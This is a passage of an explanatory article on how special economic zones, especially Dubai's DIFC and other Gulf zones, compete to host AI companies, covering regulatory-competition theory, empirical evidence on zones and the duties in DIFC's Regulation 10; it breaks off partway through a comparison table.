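# Competition among special economic zones to host AI firms

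## What are these zones, and what do they compete over?

A special economic zone is an area inside a country where the government replaces some of its ordinary rules on tax, trade, business or data with different ones. Modern zones appeared in the 1960s next to seaports and airports, and most still exist to attract factories that export. More recently, governments have used zones and newer, similar schemes to attract companies that build or run artificial intelligence. An AI company can put its head office in one country, its engineers in another and its data centres in a third, so it has a wider choice of rules than a shirt factory does. How competition for these companies affects the rules that protect everyone else, such as those on safety or personal data, depends a good deal on what a zone can offer.

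The most common definition of a special economic zone appears in *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 investment report by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. A zone needs a clearly marked area, rules different from those in the rest of the economy, and some infrastructure support. This excludes ordinary industrial parks, which have boundaries and infrastructure but no rules of their own, and most science parks.

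By that test there were 5,383 zones in 2018, according to UNCTAD's *Table 21. The Universe of Special Economic Zones (SEZs), 2018*. China alone had 2,543 of them, while all the developed economies together had 374. The newest United Nations figure, over 6,000 zones, comes from UNCTAD's *12th World Free Zones Organization World Congress*, a video message to the industry's gathering in Panama in May 2026, which does not explain how the zones were counted. Other counts differ partly because they include different things. fDi Intelligence, a trade magazine, reports both the World Free Zones Organization's total of more than 7,000 and the 4,921 that the advisory firm Adrianople Group found after leaving out zones with a single tenant. UNCTAD's *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development* also gives a total of 7,000, but that covers everything represented by seven associations,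 including one for science parks. So 6,000 is a reasonable but rough estimate.

### Five kinds of zone

The ordinary free zone is the oldest kind, and Jebel Ali Free Zone in Dubai is a large example. According to lawyers at Hadef & Partners in Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), the federal law of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) still applies in such zones alongside each zone's own regulations, though Jebel Ali has its own company rules in place of the federal ones. The big attraction of these zones used to be foreign ownership, because outside them a foreigner could usually hold no more than 49% of a company. The federal government dropped that limit for most activities in January 2022, so the zones now have to offer other advantages.

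The UAE's financial free zones go much further. The Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) and the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) write their own civil and commercial law and run their own courts. ADGM adopted English common law, and DIFC based its statutes on common-law principles. A software company in either zone signs contracts, raises money and settles disputes under a different legal system from the one that applies just outside it.

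A regulatory sandbox lets chosen firms test a product under supervision, often with some rules eased for a limited time. Utah created one for AI in 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, where a company can sign an agreement with the state to ease particular rules during a trial. A sandbox usually applies to a firm and its product rather than to an area, so UNCTAD's definition of a zone excludes it, even though it serves some of the same purposes.

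Charter jurisdictions are new cities or districts whose founding charters give them much more legal autonomy than ordinary zones have. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known example, but it is disputed because the country's Supreme Court struck down the legal regime behind it in 2024. The zone industry treats such places as related to ordinary zones, and the World Free Zones Organization's *Atlas* includes "Charter City" as a category.

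Infrastructure zones are the newest kind and change the fewest laws. Britain's AI Growth Zones, which the government launched in 2025 with a first site at Culham in Oxfordshire, promise data-centre builders faster planning decisions and quicker access to electricity, but leave company law and data law unchanged. In the United States, AI firms and some state governments have proposed zones to speed up data-centre building. The AI Now Institute argues in *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* that such zones lack ways to hold companies to account and rarely benefit the people who live there. The institute uses "special economic zone" loosely, to include enterprise zones and tax-financing districts, so its complaint is more about tax breaks than separate rulebooks.

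### Which rules a zone can change

Most zone laws offer financial incentives. Of the 127 laws UNCTAD reviewed, 98 give tax breaks and 94 set up a special customs regime. Only 41 simplify procedures such as registration, and 33 add protection for investors, such as a promise not to expropriate. In *Fragmenting Commercial Governance*, Allen and Ge (2026) coded more than 100 African zone laws and found tariff exemptions in 84% of them, corporate tax holidays in 80%, and exemptions from national labour law in 40%. Nigeria, for instance, bans strikes at firms that have operated in a zone for ten years or less.

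An AI firm has no interest in tariffs on cloth, though it may care a lot about tariffs on imported servers. The rules that matter most to it are:

- tax;
- company law, including which courts hear its disputes;
- data protection, which governs what personal data a firm can use to train a model;
- permits for buildings, power and water;
- liability, meaning who pays when a product does harm;
- AI safety duties, such as testing a model before release or reporting an incident.

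A zone can change any of these if the national government has given it the power. Governments commonly give zones power over tax and permits, but only a zone with its own civil law, such as ADGM, can rewrite company law or liability rules, and those rules apply only to disputes governed by the zone's law. AI safety duties are different because many countries have no general AI statute. A zone in one of those countries has no such duties to waive, so any AI rule it makes adds to the law.

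Firms in a zone usually remain subject to national criminal law. The two Emirati financial zones are exempt only from federal civil and commercial law, and every other federal law binds them, according to Chambers. The national government also controls national security law, including any limits on who may receive advanced chips. Nor can a zone change the law in the countries where its firms' customers live. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Similarly, a UAE free-zone company generally needs a mainland licence or branch to trade in the rest of the country.

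Treaties also constrain zones. Among more than 900 known cases in which investors took states to arbitration under a treaty, UNCTAD found 11 about zones. Seven concerned the withdrawal of benefits such as tax status. The other four concerned new restrictions or charges, including environmental requirements in Moldova that an investor challenged as a breach of the zone law's promise of stable rules. By 2019 investors had won four of the 11 cases and states three. The cases are few, but they suggest that a government can loosen a zone's rules quickly and may have to pay compensation if it tightens them later. For AI, a promise of stable rules is a bigger concession than it looks, because new evidence of danger could appear after the firms have moved in. Some treaties contain clauses against lowering standards, but those clauses are about labour and the environment.

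Enforcement and management matter as well as written rules. UNCTAD reports that even where a zone grants no exemption from health and safety law, the authorities often enforce it less there because they don't want to disturb the tenants. Allen and Ge model a political leader who picks a zone manager. A manager who leans more towards business is better at cutting the cost of doing business but leaves the leader with less control over policy. The leader's loss grows with the square of the lean (½δb², where b is the lean and δ is how much the leader minds). The leader accepts this loss when the extra investment is worth more, which in the model happens mostly where national institutions are weak.

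The data fit the prediction. The private sector holds 16.6% of zone board seats on average, and its share is about 6 percentage points higher when a country's rule of law is one standard deviation weaker. Uganda raised the private share from 33% to 70% in a 2018 reform. Nigeria's zone agency, most of whose leaders must come from the private sector, issued the strike ban, which the legislature never passed.

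### What "hosting an AI firm" means

A company could have its legal registration in ADGM, its researchers in London, its compute (the chips and data centres that train and run its models) in Texas, and most of its paying customers in Germany. Four governments could then each reasonably claim to host it, but they would have won quite different things.

A firm's registration is the easiest part to move, since it is mostly paperwork. Zones use their company law, courts and taxes to attract registrations, which bring fees and work for lawyers but not necessarily many jobs. Staff move more slowly, and a zone only partly controls what attracts them, including visas, income tax, schools, salaries and other engineers nearby.

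Firms can build data centres almost anywhere that has power, land, permits and a supply of chips, but once built, a data centre stays put for years. Foreign direct investment (FDI), money that firms put into businesses they control abroad, rose by 6% worldwide in 2025, to $1.6 trillion, and according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) a small number of megaprojects, particularly in AI infrastructure, drove most of the growth.

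Customers hardly move. A country has them because people live and work there, which gives it power that a small zone can't get by writing a clever law.

The split matters for safety because each part of an AI firm's business gives a government a different kind of power over it. The government where the data centre is located can inspect it or cut its electricity. The government where the firm is registered can fine or dissolve it, and the government where its customers are can bar the product. A zone that announces it has attracted an AI firm may have gained all of these parts or only a registered address.

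### Do zones pay off for their hosts?

Governments set up zones because they expect investment and jobs, but the results are weaker than the number of zones suggests. UNCTAD concluded in 2019 that many zones are underused, and that a zone usually stops growing faster than the country around it once it has filled up. In its survey of 120 investment promotion agencies, 47% said that zones had significantly boosted foreign investment in their country, while 30% said that zones had not attracted significantly more of it. Many of these agencies promote zones themselves, so their negative answers are stronger evidence than their positive ones.

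In *Do Special Economic Zones Boost Employment?*, Limosani, Millemaci and colleagues pooled 851 estimates of the zones' effect on jobs from 33 studies. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, the average effect fell to nearly zero, though developing countries still showed significant gains.

The May 2026 draft by Allen and Ge is the most direct recent test of how zones affect investment. Using the dates when governments designated more than 500 zones across Africa, they compared each country with itself as its number of active zones changed, after removing changes common to all the countries in a given year. Having more active zones was associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more FDI a year, or roughly $300 million. This gain was about the same whether a country's rule of law was strong or weak, but the share of complex goods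 in exports rose with new zones only where the rule of law was weaker than average.

The design is careful, but it isn't an experiment, and it can't rule out that a government may designate a zone just when investors are already showing interest. The outcome measured is investment into the whole country, so a foreign firm that moves from the capital into the zone doesn't count as a gain, but one that picks Kenya over Tanzania does. The estimate therefore can't separate new investment from investment that a neighbour lost, which is the distinction that matters for competing zones.

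*Place-based Policies and Household Wealth in Africa*, by Amalitinga Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova, used household surveys from 10 countries between 1990 and 2020 and found that families living near a new zone grew wealthier relative to the national average, mostly within 10 km of it. Selective migration did not explain the gain. Gourdon, Githinji and colleagues studied more than 230 African zones and found more sophisticated exports and better access to markets, but little diversification into new products.

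These zones mostly hold factories and warehouses. A data centre employs few people once it is running, and a registered office may employ fewer still, so the household gains may not carry over to AI. Firms can also stay after a zone's special rules end. Shannon in Ireland, by many accounts the first modern zone, no longer has a separate tax or regulatory regime, but in 2019 it still had 170 companies and about 8,000 workers.

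### Competition, arbitrage and three possible outcomes

Regulatory competition means that governments change their rules to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere. Poland's zones, for example, had drawn $35 billion of investment by mid-2018, but Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia were offering tax exemptions anywhere on their territory. This was one reason Poland extended its zone terms to the whole country that year.

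In regulatory arbitrage, a firm places an activity where the rules suit it while still serving customers elsewhere. This doesn't require a government to cut its rules for firms, because a firm can exploit a difference between two countries' rules that neither government created with firms in mind. A government can also cut its rules for firms that never come.

Competition among AI hosts could go three ways. In a race to the bottom, each place weakens its rules to match its rivals, and all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. In Delaware-style specialization, named after the small US state where most of America's largest companies register, one place attracts a type of legal business through its expertise, courts and predictability. In a California effect, a large market's strict rules spread because losing that market would cost firms more than complying, so firms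 follow the rules elsewhere too or other places copy them.

Critics have long accused export zones of a race to the bottom over labour conditions. Xavier Cirera and Rajith Lakshman reviewed 59 studies of employment, wages and working conditions in such zones for 3ie, a body that funds and reviews impact studies, and found very mixed results. UNCTAD argued in 2019 that lax social and environmental rules were no longer an advantage because firms fear for their reputations, though in the same chapter it described weak enforcement inside zones.

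## When does competition push rules down, sort firms or push rules up?

Economists first analysed this kind of competition among American suburbs. Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) argued that people reveal how much they want shared services, such as parks and police, when they choose where to live. The leading theorists of public finance at the time believed that no market could settle how much a government should spend on these services, because people would understate how much they wanted them and hope their neighbours paid. In Tiebout's account, a family with children picks a town that spends a lot on schools, and someone who dislikes beaches picks a town that doesn't tax him for lifeguards. With enough towns to choose from, people sort themselves among them, and towns can compete for residents without any having to offer less than its residents want.

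Tiebout's result depends on seven assumptions. People move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and don't need to live near a job (Tiebout supposes that everybody lives on dividends). No town's services help or harm its neighbours. Each town has an ideal size because something in it, such as a beach, can't grow. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to reduce their population.

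Parts of Tiebout's model fit zones quite well. A company can move its registration about as easily as his residents move house. Like the beach in his example, a zone that hosts data centres has limited capacity. It runs out of land and electricity, so some firms have to go elsewhere. A company register has no such limit, so one zone could in principle attract every firm.

Tiebout's assumption that one community's services don't affect its neighbours fails badly for zones. He knew it was unrealistic even for suburbs, since a town suffers if the next town has poor policing and benefits if the next town sprays its elm trees against disease. Where such effects are large, he thought "some form of integration" might be the answer, and gave the state police and the FBI as examples. An AI firm's customers mostly live outside the zone that hosts it, so much of the harm from a bad product would fall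 on people outside the place that set the rules. Tiebout's residents also choose services for themselves, whereas a firm that moves to a zone chooses rules that protect other people, so even perfect sorting would only match the rules to what firms want.

### Two zones and one firm

A small example shows how much depends on where the harm falls. Two zones compete for one AI firm, and each can choose strict or lax safety rules. The firm brings its host a benefit of 10. If both zones choose alike, the firm has no reason to prefer either, so each expects 5. Strict rules prevent the harm. Lax rules cause harm of 12, of which a share *s* falls on the host and the rest on people outside both zones. Suppose that the firm prefers lax rules, so that a lax zone always beats a strict one. Each zone can then expect the following:

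| | The other zone is strict | The other zone is lax |
|---|---|---|
| This zone is strict | 5 | 0 |
| This zone is lax | 10 − 12*s* | 5 − 6*s* |

A zone gains by undercutting a strict rival when 10 − 12*s* is more than 5, so when *s* is below about 0.42. It gains by matching a lax rival when 5 − 6*s* is more than 0, so when *s* is below about 0.83.

If the host bears a quarter of the harm, a zone gets 7 instead of 5 by undercutting a strict rival. Both zones therefore go lax, and each ends up with 3.5. This is a race to the bottom, because each would have got 5 if both had stayed strict. They could agree to stay strict, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to enforce it.

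Now suppose the host bears 60% of the harm. Two strict zones both stay strict, because undercutting the other would leave a zone with 2.8, less than it would get by staying strict. But if both zones are already lax, neither will tighten its rules alone, because it would lose the firm and get nothing instead of the 1.4 it would get by staying lax. The outcome therefore depends on where the zones started. If they agreed to tighten together, the agreement would need no enforcement once both had done it. When the host bears more than 83% of the harm, each zone prefers strict rules whatever the other does.

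People outside the zones fare worst when *s* is zero. Each zone then expects 5 whether both are strict or both are lax, so the two have no reason to discuss an agreement. People elsewhere suffer harm of 12 while the zones share a benefit of 10. Only pressure from the places that bear the harm could fix this.

In general, a host gains by undercutting when the harm it would bear, a share *s* of the total, is less than half of what the firm is worth to it. More dangerous technology should therefore make a host more careful, but only if the host bears a significant share of the harm. A city of 800,000 people has about one ten-thousandth of the world's population. If a misused AI model did harm evenly across the world, this city would gain by undercutting until the total harm reached 5,000 times what the firm was worth to it.

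Competition works differently when the harm stays local. *Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous* (1995) models a polluting firm that can run a plant in each of two regions, supply both from one plant, or close. If people dislike the pollution moderately, the regions usually undercut each other's pollution taxes. If they dislike it a great deal, each region wants the plant to be in the other one, and the two will probably raise their taxes until the firm closes. Data centres, which are noisy and use a lot of power, could lead zones to compete to keep them out in this way, but a chatbot that does its damage abroad could not.

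All of this assumes that rules decide where the firm goes, which is often false. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, company law and banking. A race happens only if firms move because of differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions held only rarely. More often, politics inside each place produced a mixed pattern that looked like Tiebout's sorting. Where rules did become more alike, the cause was usually imitation or deliberate agreement.

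*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes Debora Spar and David Yoffie's argument that firms put the most downward pressure on rules when their products or main inputs are much alike, when countries differ a lot, and when moving costs little and wastes little earlier investment. Registering an AI company comes close to meeting these conditions, but the owner of a data centre can play governments off against each other only until construction starts.

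### When strict rules attract firms

The race in this example reverses if only a firm under strict rules can sell in a large market worth 9 to it. Strict rules cost the firm 4, so it is 5 better off in a strict zone. A zone that is strict while its rival is lax gets the whole benefit of 10, and the lax zone gets nothing. Strict rules are then the better choice whatever the rival does, even if *s* is zero and the zones care nothing for outsiders. If the market were worth less than 4, competition would push rules down again.

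David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) uses the history of consumer and environmental rules to argue that free trade can strengthen such rules, contrary to the common belief that it weakens them. Vogel called this the California effect. A firm that exports to a rich, strict market has to meet that market's standards anyway. Making one version of a product for every market is cheaper than making two, and a strict rule at home hurts local competitors that haven't yet learned to comply. So the exporter lobbies its own government for the stricter rule, often alongside campaigners who want it for other reasons.

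In the 1980s, German carmakers already built cars that met American emission limits, so when public worry about acid rain grew in Germany, their position strengthened the government's case for tighter limits across the European Community. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) describe this case in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* and test whether the pattern holds more widely. They found that developing countries that export cars and parts to markets with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves, as do countries with more foreign investment in their car industry. These associations can't show that trade caused the stricter standards, but the study measured trade more precisely than earlier ones. Those had mixed results partly because they counted trade in all goods with all countries, while this one looked only at cars and at how strict the importing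 countries' standards were.

Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the effect more likely:

- the rule concerns the product itself, more than how the firm made it;
- the strict market is large compared with the exporter's own;
- complying costs little compared with losing the market;
- the country's main customers really are stricter than it is.

Two trade disputes show how much the cost of changing rules matters. When the European Community restricted fur from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States tightened their policies. When the Community banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States lost an important market but didn't change its rules, because the change would have cost its farmers much more.

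The condition about products may be the hardest one for AI to meet. A buyer can't tell whether a piece of steel came from a clean furnace or a dirty one, so a steelmaker gains little by copying a foreign rule on furnaces. A German regulator can test whether a chatbot labels its output or gives dangerous medical advice, but it can't learn from the chatbot how well the developer guards its model against theft, or what the developer tested before using the model internally. A large market should have less influence on rules about those matters, as with furnace rules, unless selling there requires proof of how the firm works.

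The example also assumes that the zone's strictness opens the market. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign sellers too, so a firm could register in a lax zone, meet the European rules on its own for the products it sells in Europe, and collect the 9 anyway. The strict zone then gains no advantage, and the firm can follow looser rules for its other customers. Competition pushes rules up only if a strict zone offers something more, such as a safety certificate that foreign regulators accept. In Anu Bradford's account of the "Brussels effect", the European version of the California effect, firms apply one standard everywhere only under certain conditions. Vogel and Kagan also relay a warning from the political scientist Miles Kahler that large markets don't always prefer strict rules. The United States has at times preferred looser rules in finance and telecommunications, and a large market can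 export those too.

### When zones specialize

In the examples so far, firms all rank the zones in the same order. Zones specialize only if firms want different things. Suppose two zones compete for 20 firms, each worth 1 to its host. Ten want a court that understands software contracts, and ten want a regulator that can approve medical AI quickly and credibly. No firm will come without the service it wants. If both zones build the court, they share ten firms and get 5 each. If one builds the court and the other builds the medical regulator, they get 10 each, and neither has to weaken a safety rule.

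This holds only while each service is hard to copy. If both zones could offer both services, firms would have little reason to prefer either, and the zones would go back to competing on price or strictness. A zone needs years to build up judges with a long record of decisions or a regulator whose approval foreign buyers trust. Other zones can quickly copy an exemption from a safety rule, so it is a poor basis for a lasting specialty. American company lawyers have disagreed about whether Delaware won through expertise or by favouring managers over shareholders since William Cary and Ralph Winter took opposite sides in the 1970s.

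Firms may also want different places to have similar rules. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that American states tend to settle on mainstream rules because companies ask for rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and states that stay close to the norm are less likely to provoke federal intervention. The same reasons apply to zones, and the last may matter more for them because a national government or court can abolish a zone's special powers.

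### When countries with their own markets respond

The countries where a firm's customers live can respond to what it does in a zone. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate AI, and firms then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce harder, for example by applying its law to firms abroad whose products affect its citizens. Firms may then leave the market.

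Within one country, the game has four possible results. The government may not regulate, because it sees little harm, enforcement would cost too much or the industry has captured it. If it does regulate, firms may adapt their products and comply. Alternatively, some firms may comply while others evade, which gives consumers uneven protection. Or firms may withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China rather than follow its censorship laws.

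Zones matter most in the third of these cases, since a zone can give a firm a base for evading rules. The host keeps that business only as long as the governments of the firm's customers tolerate it.

The game changes when many countries play it at once, because each also wants to attract firms and to protect its own industry. Lancieri and colleagues again describe four results:

- *Multiple local regimes.* Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion, which works if complying in several places is cheap.
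- *International harmonization.* Governments agree on common or compatible rules once the differences become too costly.
- *Unilateral imposition.* One large market's rules spread, as when Apple moved its phones worldwide to the USB-C charger that the EU required.
- *Global fragmentation.* Countries insist on their own AI rules at any cost, and firms build separate products or abandon some markets.

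They forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules where they see the most at stake, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate selectively elsewhere, perhaps in clubs of allied countries. They thought neither worldwide harmonization nor a Brussels effect for AI was likely in the short to medium term. Their main evidence was the January 2025 executive order in which President Trump removed several of his predecessor's AI safety measures. They also cited a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress did not pass that ban, so the United States has moved less firmly toward deregulation than they feared.

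The model assigns no numbers to costs or benefits, so the forecast is a judgement about politics that the game helps to organize. The forecast suggests that if the large powers keep control of chips and data, zones can compete over company law, tax and permits, while larger governments decide the matters that most affect safety. It also leaves room for what Lancieri and colleagues call the real risk, a different kind of downward race in which companies persuade one government after another to adopt the same weak rules.

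### Do weaker rules buy a lead?

National governments often defend weak AI rules by saying that a strict country will fall behind its rivals. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it holds only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow firms enough to matter, and the safety gained by reaching the frontier first outweighs the added risk.

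Abiri's evidence is strongest against the idea that a lead in AI lasts. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Cheaper computing, published models and researchers who change jobs all spread what one firm learns. If a lead lasts only months, Abiri argues, a country that gives up safeguards to get it accepts a permanent risk for a temporary gain. The figures are old by AI standards, and they show only that fairly light rules didn't preserve America's lead, not how the gap would have changed under strict rules.

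Abiri's case that rules don't slow firms much is weaker, because most of his evidence comes from other industries. He cites environmental standards that led firms to innovate and drug reviews that became faster once the regulator had fixed deadlines. He presents one survey as early evidence from AI regulation, but it is about investors in digital assets. He also accepts that badly designed rules do harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

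The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, disagrees. Its *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that Western firms have to divert engineers and capital into compliance, while Chinese competitors with state backing face no comparable burden at home and expand abroad. Part of the paper is about the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, so it is less informative about safety rules. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. That example undermines ITIF's claim about China but supports its claim that rules slow firms down.

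The two sides could agree more than they do, since a rule can slow a firm by six months without depriving its country of a lasting lead. But a zone doesn't need to be ahead in AI, and it keeps the data centres it has won even if every rival copies its rules next month. So Abiri's argument is a good reason for a large country to keep its safeguards, but a much weaker one for a zone.

### How to tell the outcomes apart

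Each outcome should leave different traces in data, but the most obvious one, countries' standards moving together, is ambiguous. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labour standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law. This is consistent with a race to the bottom, but standards that move together can also rise together, and countries may copy each other for reasons unrelated to investment.

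A better test for a race to the bottom is whether a government responds when its rivals are laxer than it is, because it might lose firms, but takes little notice when they are stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, applied this test to American states' enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States reacted to the states they competed with, but not in this one-sided way. Years later, Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, did find the one-sided reaction in 35 years of surface mining and air pollution enforcement. The answer seems to depend on which rules and years a study covers, so a few years of data on AI zones are unlikely to settle much.

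Any such study should track enforcement as well as written rules. The table sets out what to look for.

| Outcome | How the rules would move | Where the firms would go | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Zones loosen rules, or enforce them less, soon after a rival does, and rarely follow a rival that tightens | Similar firms move to the laxer zone and keep selling to the same customers | Zones follow stricter rivals as often as laxer ones |
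| Delaware-style specialization | Zones' rules stay different for years | Firms cluster by line of business and stay even when a rival offers lower fees | A rival copies the law and the firms leave |
| California effect | Zones tighten towards a large market's rules, earliest for rules on products | Firms that sell to the strict market choose strict zones or lobby for strict rules | Zones whose firms sell little to that market tighten just as much |
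| Little real competition | Rules change with politics at home, whatever rivals do | Firms choose on power, chips, staff or tax, and ignore differences in safety rules | Rules change soon after a rival wins or loses a large firm |

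## What do the Gulf's zones offer AI firms?

The financial free zones of Dubai and Abu Dhabi offer AI firms separate company law, courts and data rules. Most of the AI firms that register there seem to be small. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia also offer electricity, land and capital for very large data centres. Neither offer depends much on weak AI rules. On paper, Dubai's zone, the DIFC, regulates AI that uses personal data more strictly than the UAE mainland does, and Saudi Arabia has proposed letting foreign firms operate under their own countries' laws.

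### Dubai's AI licence and campus

The Dubai AI Campus is a cluster of AI companies within DIFC's start-up hub. It opened in May 2024 with more than 75 registered businesses and 10,000 square feet of space, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed inaugurates Dubai AI Campus cluster*. Later that year DIFC launched the Dubai AI Licence, which lets a company operate in the zone but doesn't certify that its products are safe. At the launch, DIFC's chief executive, Arif Amiri, said the campus's goals for 2028 were 500 companies, 3,000 jobs and $300 million of investment, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *DIFC rolls out first of its kind AI licence*.

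Companies have registered faster than planned. Fast Company Middle East (2026) reported more than 400 on the campus by the middle of 2026, and by October there were more than 500, according to *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan*, a report by the radio station TAG 91.1. The station also reported that the campus had already passed its original five-year targets, and that Sheikh Hamdan, the crown prince of Dubai, approved a new target that month of more than 1,000 AI companies and over 5,000 skilled jobs by 2030.

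That is true of the number of companies, but less clear for the other two targets. Companies on the campus have raised over AED 1 billion, or about $272 million at the dirham's fixed exchange rate, so they have reached $300 million only if the actual total is about 10% higher. The announcement gave no figure for jobs so far. The new target also works out to five jobs per company, down from six under the old one.

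The Dubai AI Campus hosted about 180 AI companies in 2025, but 315 held the AI licence, according to Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Festival to take place during Dubai AI Week 2026*. At least 135 licence holders, or 43%, were therefore not on the campus. DIFC now plans a new building of 100,000 square feet with computing facilities, according to TradeArabia's *Dubai AI Campus to build new 100,000-sq-ft facility in DIFC*. If all 5,000 people worked there, each would have 20 square feet, enough for a desk and a chair, so most of the jobs would have to be in other buildings or other cities.

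Some of the growth in AI firms would probably have happened without an AI policy, because DIFC as a whole is growing quickly. It gained 2,200 companies in the first nine months of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, according to Al Bayan's *«دبي المالي العالمي» يستقطب 2200 شركة جديدة خلال 9 أشهر* (2026).

### Regulation 10, duty by duty

DIFC's main AI rule is Regulation 10 of its data protection regulations, in force since 1 September 2023. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) called it one of the first pieces of UAE legislation to mention AI. Regulation 10 covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy, processes personal data and produces output from it, which would include most chatbots and hiring tools.

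The regulation puts most of the responsibility on the "deployer", the person under whose authority or for whose benefit a system runs, even if another company hosts it. An "operator" runs the system on the deployer's instructions. A bank that buys a lending model is thus responsible for it and can't pass the blame to its supplier. The text, which appears in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, sets these duties:

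- *Training.* Anyone who uses personal data to train a system has to meet the same general requirements as for any other use of personal data.
- *Notice.* Users must learn, when they first use a system, that it may process their data without human direction. The notice has to explain the system's purposes, the limits on any purposes it can set for itself, how the firm uses the output, the safeguards, and the codes or certificates that the design follows.
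- *Human intervention.* On request, the firm has to show evidence of an algorithm that makes the system ask for a human in three situations: when its processing may treat someone unfairly, when the authorities need access to data in a criminal matter, and when it may break DIFC's separate rules on digital communications.
- *Register.* The firm has to keep a list of the system's uses, say whether it makes decisions entirely by itself, and record who receives the data and where they are.
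- *Design.* Systems have to be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable.
- *Purposes.* Nobody may sell or use a system commercially if it can set purposes for itself outside principles and limits that humans have defined.

A firm may shorten its evidence to protect trade secrets, but the data protection commissioner can demand the full version. The rules also apply to some systems that hold no ordinary personal data. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) notes that an avatar that looks or behaves like an identifiable person may count as that person's data.

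The strictest rule covers high-risk systems, which are roughly those using new technology that materially increases the danger to people's rights or security. Nobody may use such a system commercially until the commissioner has published audit and certification requirements for it, the system meets them, it processes data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved, and the firm has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, a role modelled on the data protection officer. The regulation joins these conditions with "and", so a firm must meet all of them, although Mayer Brown joins them with "or", which would let a firm go ahead simply by appointing the officer.

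The difference matters because the certification requirements were late. In January 2026 Mayer Brown still expected the commissioner to issue them later in the year. Read literally, DIFC's rules had by then prohibited high-risk AI for more than two years, while the zone was recruiting hundreds of AI companies. Perhaps few of them did high-risk work, or perhaps the zone didn't enforce the prohibition. It is also unclear whether the zone enforces the other duties, such as keeping a register, which is little burden to a firm if nobody asks to see it.

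DIFC proposed changes to its Data Protection Regulations in a consultation that closed on 18 July 2026. Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026) describes them as refinements more than a restructuring. They would add safety, including the risk of physical harm, to the list of design principles. Firms that don't need an Autonomous Systems Officer would still have to make someone responsible for compliance. If no suitable code or certificate exists yet for a system, the commissioner could ask for an impact assessment or convene a body to review it.

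The most interesting proposal is a new Regulation 11, which would let the commissioner recognise outside certificates. A firm already certified under a recognised foreign scheme might then avoid a second process in Dubai. This would bring foreign standards into the zone easily, as in a California effect. It wouldn't open any foreign market, though, because a German regulator would have no duty to recognise a certificate from Dubai.

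Even with these changes, Regulation 10 would remain a rule about personal data. It doesn't require a developer to test whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, to protect the model from theft or to report an accident, so a frontier developer could comply with all of it and still release a dangerous model.

DIFC uses the regulation in its marketing. In April 2026 it announced a plan to become an "AI-native" financial centre, and Dubai Media Office's *DIFC to become the world's first AI Native financial centre* presents Regulation 10 as part of the plan's foundation. In the same announcement, DIFC promises future rules for AI agents and robots, and cites being less constrained by older regulation than some other centres as an advantage. It also forecasts $3.5 billion in economic benefits and 25,000 jobs, five times the campus's target, but does not explain how it arrived at either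 figure. DIFC evidently thinks some customers want rules, which fits specialization better than a race to the bottom.

### How the zones compare with the mainland

The UAE passed a national data protection law in 2021 but left much of the detail to later regulations, which it had still not issued by mid-2025. Firms were to have six months to comply once the regulations were issued. The law exempts companies in free zones that have their own data laws, so DIFC and ADGM companies follow their zones' rules.

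Both financial zones changed their data rules in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Key Legal Updates in the UAE*. DIFC's changes included a right for people to sue for compensation in the DIFC Courts when a firm breaks the data law. ADGM's main data rules date from 2021 and closely follow the EU's data protection law. They provide for an independent supervisor, fines of up to $28 million and a right to challenge fully automated decisions, but have no counterpart to DIFC's Regulation 10.

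| Matter | In the zones | On the mainland | Zones compared with mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users about AI | DIFC: detailed notice at first use | Information about automated decisions, on request | DIFC stricter |
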